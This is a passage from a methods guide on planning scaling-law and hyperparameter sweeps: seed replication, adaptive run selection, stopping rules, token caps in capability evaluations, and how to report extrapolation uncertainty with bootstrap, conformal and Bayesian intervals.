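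The team needs closely spaced values to locate a jump. Three values can place it only within a 100-fold range. Twenty-four values narrow this to a 1.5-fold range if every run is typical, but one unlucky run can look like a dip or move the apparent jump.

Running several seeds at the same value is the only direct way to measure the spread between runs. Eight seeds give the standard deviation at each value to within about 27%, and three seeds to within about 50%. The team could pool the eight groups of three and get to about 18%, but only by assuming that the spread is the same at every value. That assumption would have failed in Zhao's addition experiments, where the results split into two clusters at some model sizes but not others.

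Ecologists face the same choice when they measure, for example, plant growth across a range of temperatures. *How to optimally allocate sampling effort in experimental ecology* (Schweiger, Garthen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations with seemingly conflicting results. Designs without repeats predicted the curve better when its shape was unknown, but repeats could help when the shape was simple and known in advance. *To replicate, or not to replicate* (2019) objected that the case against repeats relied on a faulty measure of success.

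The measure of accuracy matters. Schweiger and colleagues ran new simulations with 6 to 96 samples and six curve shapes. At the more realistic noise level, the number of repeats and whether the shape was known together explained 26% of the variation in accuracy when accuracy meant correlation with the true curve, but only 2% and 4% under two measures that require the predictions to match the curve. For the average curve, then, the choice between 8 values and 24 may not matter much. The location of a jump and the spread between seeds are better grounds for choosing.

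A team that expects a jump can do better by spending the 24 runs in stages:

1. Run nine values about threefold apart, with one seed each.
2. Find the neighbors whose results differ most, and run two more seeds at each. If the difference disappears, it was luck.
3. Run three seeds at the midpoint of the gap, then three more at the midpoint of whichever half still contains the jump.
4. Use the last five runs for new seeds on either side of the remaining gap.

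This places the jump within a 1.3-fold range, with five or six seeds on each side. But it can miss a narrow peak between two neighboring settings with similar results, like the double-descent peak that falls between 50 and 200 features. If theory predicts a peak, the team should put runs where it is expected, even if the pilot looks flat there.

Fitting a formula with a threshold can't replace these runs. *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology* found that using standard criteria to choose between models led to false thresholds in 6.5% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the method, the slope and the design. Piecewise regression, which joins straight lines at a breakpoint, performed worst.

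### Choose the next run where the fit is least certain

Neighboring results are a crude guide to where the next run should go, but a fitted model can also show where its predictions are uncertain. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 1.6 million synthetic scaling curves, including some that fall, rise and fall again. Given a few real measurements, the network predicts a range of outcomes for each unmeasured value. The researchers started with four measurements, then repeatedly added the one where the network's prediction was most uncertain.

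The approach is useful because, as Lee's team points out, a flat stretch at the start of a curve may mean either that the loss has levelled off or that it has yet to fall. But the network's uncertainty depends on the curves it was trained on. Those curves always turn down again after a rise, so it predicts that any rising loss will eventually fall. It also failed to predict a rise when given only a falling stretch.

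The least certain value is often the most expensive to test, and it may have little bearing on the claim. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, therefore score each possible run as

score = expected reduction in error at the target scale / cost^0.4

With this exponent, a run that costs ten times as much needs an expected error reduction 2.5 times as large to get the same score. The expected reduction is large when several fits match the existing data but make different predictions for the target.

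For example, predictions from the two sets of constants for Chinchilla's law compared earlier agree at 20 tokens per parameter, but for a 1-billion-parameter model they differ about twice as much at 2 tokens per parameter as at 200. A run at 2 is therefore the better test, and it takes a hundredth of the compute.

Li's team tested the method on 65 scaling laws in eight kinds of task. In six kinds, the method could use up to 10% of the compute needed for all the available runs. In the other two, where the runs needed more similar amounts of compute, the limit was 50%. They scored the predictions at the target scale by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.

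| Runs used to fit the law | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Chosen by Li's method | 0.79 |
| All available runs | 0.71 |
| The more expensive half | 0.61 |
| The cheaper half | 0.32 |

The last row is a truncated sweep, and it predicts large runs poorly even though it contains half of the data. Adding every low-compute run to a fit can also worsen predictions, because the formula is then fitted partly to small models that follow a slightly different trend. A standard design criterion that considers only the single best fit averaged 0.77, so older methods account for part of the improvement.

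The savings may be smaller in practice. Li's method chose from runs that other teams had already completed, and those teams had picked sensible ranges. It also needs about 2.5 low-compute runs for each constant in the formula before it can start choosing, or 12 to 13 for Chinchilla's law.

### Fix the stopping rule in advance

A team that keeps adding runs until its own method is ahead will eventually get that result by luck. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a comparison of two groups with no real difference. Checking the data 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies, instead of the intended 5%. A method based on e-values, a measure of evidence designed for repeated checks, gave a false positive in 2.2%.

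The rule for a sweep should cover the range as well as the number of seeds. In the learning-rate example, the rule might be to extend each method's range threefold at a time until the best value has two worse values on each side, up to nine values per method. Applying the same rule to both methods matters as much as its details. If a method reaches nine values and its best result is still at an edge, the comparison is unresolved.

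When evaluators repeatedly test a finished model, they can stop once their estimate of its score is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that does this automatically. It stops when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. This interval contains the true score with 97% probability under the tool's statistical model. As a backup, the tool also stops when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tasks need to be in random order, because a run that starts with the easy ones would give a precise but inflated score.

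Scores near zero look precise very early, which is dangerous when a single success would be important. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop, so the actual interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point instead of 5.

In nine test settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. The scores changed by 0.6 points on average and by at most 2.2. Ten attempts per question is generous, and AISI says leaner evaluations would save less. The safeguard for rare successes never triggered in these settings, because even the lowest score was around 5%, so Pilditch tested it separately.

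However, if a token cap is too low, optstop will only reach a precise estimate of the capped score sooner. It doesn't correct the truncation, so evaluators still have to choose the cap.

### Cost per success is not a capability limit

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular described one way to choose a cap for hacking tasks, which is to find the budget with the lowest cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the measured curves, it fell as the budget grew and then rose again. It is high at small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed. It rises at large budgets because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake or face a task the model can't do.

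The table shows an invented example of 100 attempts, with tokens priced at $1 per million. Every success comes just as the attempt reaches one of the caps, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Token cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 million | 20 | $494 | $25 | $16 |
| 10 million | 35 | $894 | $26 | $27 |
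| 20 million | 45 | $1,544 | $34 | $65 |
| 50 million | 52 | $3,194 | $61 | $236 |

Cost per success is lowest at 5 million tokens, where the model solves 20% of the tasks, but its success rate more than doubles with more tokens. Knowing this minimum is useful to a company that has many similar tasks and doesn't need to finish any particular one.

Someone who needs a specific task done should look at the last column. If a success is worth $100, it makes sense to raise the cap to 20 million tokens but not to 50 million. If token prices fell to a third of their current level, the last step would cost $79 per success and would be worthwhile, although the minimum would still be at 5 million. An attacker might raise the cap much further if the target were valuable.

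AISI suggests that evaluators can use the minimum to get the most out of capability estimates without overspending. This is reasonable for estimating the cost of a typical success, but a safety evaluation that stopped there could miss the successes that matter most. The same post describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, an increase that could be enough to cross a risk threshold.

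For capability evaluations, AISI said in July 2026 that it was working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach (the hardest tasks it can solve) has stopped rising with more compute. While reach is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

The check has to include tasks hard enough for reach to keep rising, or the model will run out of tasks. It also has to be repeated for different kinds of work. AISI mentions that a recent model made progress with up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Even then, the result may not hold for an agent with different software, as McFadyen and colleagues caution about their own flat curves.

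### When a wide sweep costs too much

Many teams lack the compute for a wide sweep at full scale, but they can do most of the sweep on small models. For example, a team with twice the compute needed for its largest run could do that run once, plus 5 runs with a tenth of the compute, 25 with a hundredth and 250 with a thousandth. These 281 runs span a thousandfold range of compute. Most of the tuning goes to the smallest models, which need it most, and 250 is close to the 256 settings per size that gave Lourie's team an accurate scaling law.

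For agents, scoring the low end of the range can be almost free. *Beyond Success Rate* replays finished attempts under a lower spending cap and counts any that would have exceeded it as failures. Because the scores at both caps come from the same attempts, luck affects them in similar ways. Replays can't show what would happen under a higher cap, so the evaluator should spend the money on attempts with a high cap and calculate the scores at lower caps from those.

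If the budget is still too small, Google advises running more points or being less ambitious. The second option needs no extra compute. Comparing two well-tuned optimizers at 100 million parameters supports a narrow claim, while comparing ten optimizers at 10 billion parameters with one learning rate each may support no claim at all.

A team that can do only one large run can still test its forecasting method by setting aside its largest pilot run, predicting the result from the smaller ones, and checking the prediction. If the method fails there, the team has no reason to trust it at ten or a hundred times the scale. If it succeeds, the team should write down its prediction for the large run before starting.

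The large run is most informative where rival theories disagree, as Hoffmann's and Kaplan's did about how large Chinchilla should be. A single run can contradict a forecast, but it can't measure the variation between seeds at that scale. It also can't show that one method beats another unless somebody has trained the other equally well.

Small runs may also give no sign of what happens at larger sizes. Li and colleagues warn that their method becomes less reliable if an abrupt change occurs beyond the range of the pilot runs and the formula can't represent it. Choosing small runs more carefully can't solve that problem, so a team that suspects such a change should move some of its budget from the small runs to one or two intermediate sizes.

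## How should extrapolation and its uncertainty be reported?

Even a carefully planned sweep often ends well below the scale of interest, and a forecast for that scale can be wrong for four reasons. Runs with the same settings differ by chance. The fitted coefficients are uncertain because the sweep had few runs or covered a short range. The formula may have the wrong functional form. And the system may change beyond the tested range, for instance if the large run uses different data or the model starts to solve the task in another way.

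Ordinary error bars cover, at best, the noise and the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. Readers who assume they cover all the uncertainty will trust long extrapolations too much.

### The error of a straight-line forecast

The simplest forecast extends a straight line fitted to n runs. If both axes are logarithmic, the line is a power law without a floor. The standard error of the forecast for one new run at x0 is

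s·√(1 + 1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the scatter of the runs around the line, x̄ is the average of the tested values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 under the root accounts for the new run's noise. The other two terms come from uncertainty in the line's height and slope, and the last grows with distance from x̄.

Suppose five runs are evenly spaced over four factors of ten, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then x̄ is 2 and Sxx is 10. A forecast four factors of ten beyond the last run, at x = 8, has an error of s·√(1 + 0.2 + 3.6), or 2.2s. If the five runs are instead evenly spaced over a single factor of ten, from 0 to 1, Sxx falls to 0.625. A forecast the same distance beyond the last run, at x = 5, then has an error of s·√(1 + 0.2 + 32.4), or 5.8s.

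With only five runs, s is poorly known, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side of the forecast. If the runs scatter by 2% around the line, the interval runs from 13% below the forecast to 15% above it for the wide sweep, and from 31% below to 45% above for the packed sweep.

Both calculations assume that the line continues. Suppose loss follows L = 2 + 10^(−x/10), with no noise and a floor of 2 nats. Runs at x = 0 to 4 give losses from 3.00 down to 2.40. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these losses fits each loss to within 1% and has an R² of 0.99. At x = 8 it predicts a loss of 1.90, with a 95% interval from 1.77 to 2.04. The true loss is 2.16, which is above the interval, and the predicted loss is below the floor.

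The fitted line is slightly too low at both ends and slightly too high in the middle, which is a warning sign. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for such patterns before using a fit to plan a larger run. Adding a floor to the formula would solve the problem here, but they point out that the estimated floor is also uncertain, and that its uncertainty is correlated with the uncertainty in the slope.

### Why an interval for the curve is too narrow for a new run

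Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They resample the runs with replacement, refit the formula, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of the refitted curves shows how much the fit depends on which runs were in the sample.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use the bootstrap for the uncertainty of their coefficients but warn against using it to estimate the error of a new prediction. The bootstrap measures how much the fitted curve varies, but it leaves out the scatter of new results around that curve and any error from a badly chosen formula.

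The problem gets worse as the sweep gets larger. If a team repeats each of the five evenly spaced runs 100 times, the error of the line at x = 8 falls to 0.19s. The error for a single new run is still 1.02s, because the new run has its own random variation. A 95% interval for the line would contain that run only about 29% of the time, even if the formula were exactly right.

Published confidence intervals can be too narrow even for the coefficients. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published figures and refitted the loss formula. They found that Hoffmann's constants fit the data poorly and that the reported intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably used fewer than 500. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the number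 of runs, the reported intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 35.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the refitted law as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, this law gives a loss of 1.97 nats and Hoffmann's constants give 1.94. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens, the predictions are 1.85 and 1.75, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.10 nats. But the refit supports Hoffmann's practical advice better than the original fit did, because the refitted exponent for model size, 0.51, is closer to the team's other two estimates.

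Rounding an exponent can also make a forecast inaccurate. Changing β in Hoffmann's law from 0.28 to 0.285 lowers Chinchilla's data term by 13%, or 0.02 nats, so two decimal places are too few for an exponent that readers will apply to a trillion tokens.

### Intervals based on past forecasting errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval using a method's errors on earlier predictions, so the new prediction must be comparable to those. Randomly chosen held-out runs don't meet this requirement when the goal is extrapolation, because most of them fall between runs used for fitting.

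Bryant and Liu therefore calibrate along the variable they want to extrapolate. If that variable is compute, the steps are:

1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the formula to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict the loss of every run above the cut, and record ln(predicted loss) − ln(observed loss).
3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, stopping once it passes 85%.
4. Find the range that holds the middle 90% of the recorded errors, and apply it to the new forecast.

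Suppose this gives 99 errors. The 90% interval then uses the 5th and 95th smallest. If these are −0.01 and +0.04 and the new forecast is 2.00 nats, the interval runs from 2.00·e^(−0.04) = 1.92 to 2.00·e^(0.01) = 2.02 nats. It extends further below the forecast than above it because the formula tended to predict losses that were too high.

Unlike a bootstrap, this procedure detects when a formula fits the data poorly. Bryant and Liu tried it on small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These models' losses are hard to describe with any of the formulas the two compared, and the intervals were wider for every formula than on Hoffmann's data.

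The method will probably give too narrow an interval for a forecast far beyond the largest run. It pools errors from predictions just above a cut with errors from predictions far above it, then multiplies every forecast by the same two factors, so the relative width doesn't grow with distance. A team planning a tenfold extrapolation could use only the errors from runs about ten times larger than each cut. The largest runs also appear above many of the cuts, so the 99 errors carry less information than 99 independent ones would.

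### Bayesian and learned forecasts

A Bayesian forecast starts with a range of possible curves, gives more weight to those that better match the measurements, and averages their predictions. It can account for noise and uncertainty in the coefficients, but it gives no weight to curves outside the starting range.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on synthetic scaling curves and compared it with other Bayesian methods on 16 real curves with double descent. They scored each method by log-likelihood, which is higher when a method gave more probability to the actual results and drops sharply when it was confidently wrong. A Bayesian power law scored −10.6 because its curves cannot rise. A Bayesian formula that allows changes of slope scored 1.3, and the network, whose training curves included rises, scored 2.6.

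When Lee's team added rising stretches to the training curves, the network's typical error on double descent fell from about 5% to 3%. Its error rose slightly, from 1.5% to 1.9%, on curves from language tasks, which are mostly simple.

The network failed to predict a rise after a falling stretch partly because of how Lee's team designed its training. They considered such turns impossible to predict, so they never cut off a training curve just before one. Whenever the visible part of a training curve ended in a fall, the hidden part kept falling. As a result, the network's intervals are usefully narrow on ordinary curves but don't account for a new turn.

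Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used real training runs instead of synthetic curves. They trained a network called NeuNeu on 144 language model training runs with scores on 66 tests. Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicts a range for the later scores. The interval between its 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%, so the intervals are only slightly too narrow on average. The errors could be larger for particular tests or kinds of models.

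NeuNeu's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves fitted to each test, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the models' actual later losses. But predicting the end of a run from its first fifth is only a fivefold extrapolation, and it requires a run that has already started.

In the same study, the logistic curves had about four times as much error on model families not used for fitting as on new random seeds. An interval calibrated only on new seeds would therefore be far too narrow for a new family.

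Developers may also want to predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller models in the same family. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to the scores of 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. The formula assigns each model four skills that depend on its size, training data and family. To form a prediction interval, they repeatedly drew plausible coefficients, a plausible skill level for the family, and then a score with random noise.

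When models such as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 were withheld, nearly all the observed scores fell inside the 95% intervals. The intervals were widest for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short narratives. Scores on these two benchmarks don't follow model size closely.

Noise in the scores, rather than uncertainty in the coefficients, accounts for most of the width. In the formula of Cai and colleagues, a score with mean μ has the variance

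μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

where φ is fitted for each benchmark. With an invented φ of 100 and a mean score of 40%, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, however many models the researchers add to the fit. Good coverage therefore isn't enough to make a forecast useful. An interval from 20% to 90% would nearly always contain the score, so authors should report the width as well.

### One dataset and two irreducible losses

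Schaipp fitted two formulas to one public collection of training runs. With Chinchilla's law, the irreducible loss came out as 1.26 nats. The other formula replaces the term for training data with separate terms for the batch size M, measured in tokens, and the number of training steps K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

With this formula, the estimated irreducible loss, E, was zero. That can't be right, because no model can predict every next word with certainty. When Schaipp added a mild penalty on extreme values of E, the estimate rose to 0.73.

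Schaipp fitted Chinchilla's law only to runs with the best batch size, and with a different setting for handling outliers, so the comparison isn't exact. But the disagreement is probably due mainly to the range of model sizes, from 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters. The size term in the new formula falls by only about a third across that 18-fold range, which makes it hard to tell apart from a constant.

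The two fits also imply different ways to spend compute. The best model size grows roughly as C^0.67 under Chinchilla's law and C^0.37 under the new one. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be about 100 times as large under the first and 13 times as large under the second. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents were closer together than these two.

Yet the new formula did well at choosing a batch size, the task it was built for. For 100 billion training tokens, it gives a best batch size of 1.12 million tokens, close to the 1.11 million from an earlier analysis of the same runs. Schaipp concludes that the formula is useful for this task but isn't the best tool for dividing compute between model size and data.

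The printed constants also need care because each is an average over five fits. For Chinchilla's law, the averages used together give a loss of 3.7 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is higher than any loss in the dataset. Authors who want readers to reuse a law should publish the complete constants of each fit.

Bryant and Liu had similar trouble with the irreducible loss. Using their own formula, they estimated it at 1.46 nats for Hoffmann's data, with a bootstrap range from 0.42 to 1.88. For one set of Porian's runs, the estimate was zero and the range extended to 2.17. Estimating it precisely would require runs that are large in parameters, data and training length all at once, and these are the most expensive runs. Like the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to early time horizons, the irreducible loss is an extrapolation into a region with no data.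 A forecast for a specific model size and amount of data is easier to check and usually more useful.

### Testing formulas on the largest runs

Predicting the largest runs from the smaller ones can also show which of several formulas to trust. Bryant and Liu did this with their own formula and five others. Theirs is

L = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of training examples the model sees, and D is the number of distinct ones. The last term in h accounts for overfitting. For each of nine datasets, one test held out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute, and another held out roughly the top tenth by amount of data. The formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On Hoffmann's data, its error on the held-out high-compute runs was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for Chinchilla's law.

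One of the two failures shows why a close fit is weak evidence. These are the typical errors on TinyStories:

| Formula | Fitted to all runs | Predicting held-out high-compute runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 7.6% | 18.3% |
| Muennighoff's, made for repeated data | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Chinchilla's | 13.7% | 16.7% |

Bryant and Liu's formula did worst of the three on the held-out runs, and Muennighoff's formula beat it in 94% of 200 bootstrap samples. Bryant and Liu's formula looks best when judged by how well it describes the runs it was fitted to, but they acknowledge that formulas with more constants almost always fit their own data better.

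The choice of held-out runs also affects which formula looks best. When Bryant and Liu held out random runs from Hoffmann's data, two rival formulas beat theirs, although theirs was better at predicting the high-compute runs. A random holdout mostly tests how well a formula predicts runs within the range it was fitted on. Small holdouts are also noisy. One of the nine datasets had only 35 usable runs, four of them held out, and Bryant and Liu give little weight to narrow wins on it.

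A successful test on held-out runs supports extrapolating about as far as the test did. In the paper's longest test, the held-out runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. This is good evidence for planning a run five times as large, but little evidence about one 1,000 times as large. A team that needs the longer forecast should hold out more of its range, even though that leaves fewer runs for the fit. For example, if the runs span a factor of 10,000 in compute, the team can fit the runs in the lowest factor of 100 and predict the rest.

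### Bends that the data don't reach

Some curves change slope partway, and an ordinary power law can't follow them. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With one break, it is

y = c + a·x^(−b) · (1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−Δb·s)

The break is at x = e. Far below it, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent b. Far above it, the exponent is b + Δb, and if that sum is negative, the curve rises. The constant s sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the power law by another such factor and adds three constants.

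This formula works well for bends inside the data. On Lee's double-descent curves, its typical error was about half that of the best formula without breaks. But if the last measurements are rising, it extends the rise forever.

It also can't find a break well beyond the last run. The table shows how far y falls below the unbroken power law in an invented example with Δb = 0.2 and c = 0.

| Position of the run | Sharp break (s = 0.5) | Gradual break (s = 1) |
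|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the break | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| A tenth of the break | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| At the break | 7% | 13% |
| Ten times the break | 37% | 38% |

If the largest run is at a tenth of the scale where a sharp break occurs, the break changes that run's result by 0.1%. For a loss of 4 nats, that is 0.004 nats, less than the 0.006 by which the loss varied between seeds in the 72-run experiment. Curves that break at ten times the scale of the largest run, at 1,000 times or nowhere would then all fit equally well. A gradual break affects results at smaller scales, but a slightly different slope could account for much of that effect.

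No choice of formula solves this, because the data don't contain the information needed to predict the bend. Without runs closer to it or a theory that predicts it, a narrow interval around a distant forecast means only that the forecast would be precise if the trend continued unchanged beyond the tested range.

### What to report

An optimum at the edge of the data can easily be mistaken for a finding. Cai and colleagues used their fitted skills to calculate the best split of compute between model size and training tokens, and limited the answer to the sizes and token counts in their data. For mathematics, common sense and logical reasoning, every optimum is at one of those limits. With 4 × 10^21 operations, the best model for mathematics would have 70 million parameters and train on 9.5 trillion tokens, or about 136,000 tokens per parameter.

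The authors identify such results as boundary solutions. Their fit supports the claim that mathematical skill gains more from extra data than from extra parameters, but it doesn't locate the best split between the two. A reader who saw only the numbers could easily mistake them for the best split.

A report on a sweep should therefore include:

- The tested range of each variable, and the values of important settings that stayed fixed.
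- The location of the best value, and whether it is at an edge of the range.
- The edge slope, with its uncertainty, for any result that was still changing at the last value.
- The runs that the authors excluded, and why. Bryant and Liu, for example, kept 35 of the 104 runs in one dataset so that all of them used the same text.
- The error in predicting the largest runs from the smaller ones.
- The forecasts of rival formulas that fit about equally well. If they disagree by more than the stated interval, the interval is too narrow.
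- The distance extrapolated, next to the range tested. "We forecast a run 100 times as large as our largest, from runs that span a factor of 30" tells readers how much the result depends on the formula.
- Wording that limits the conclusion to the range. "We saw no increase of more than 2 percentage points up to 16 examples" is a measurement, while "examples have no effect" is a forecast for every larger number.
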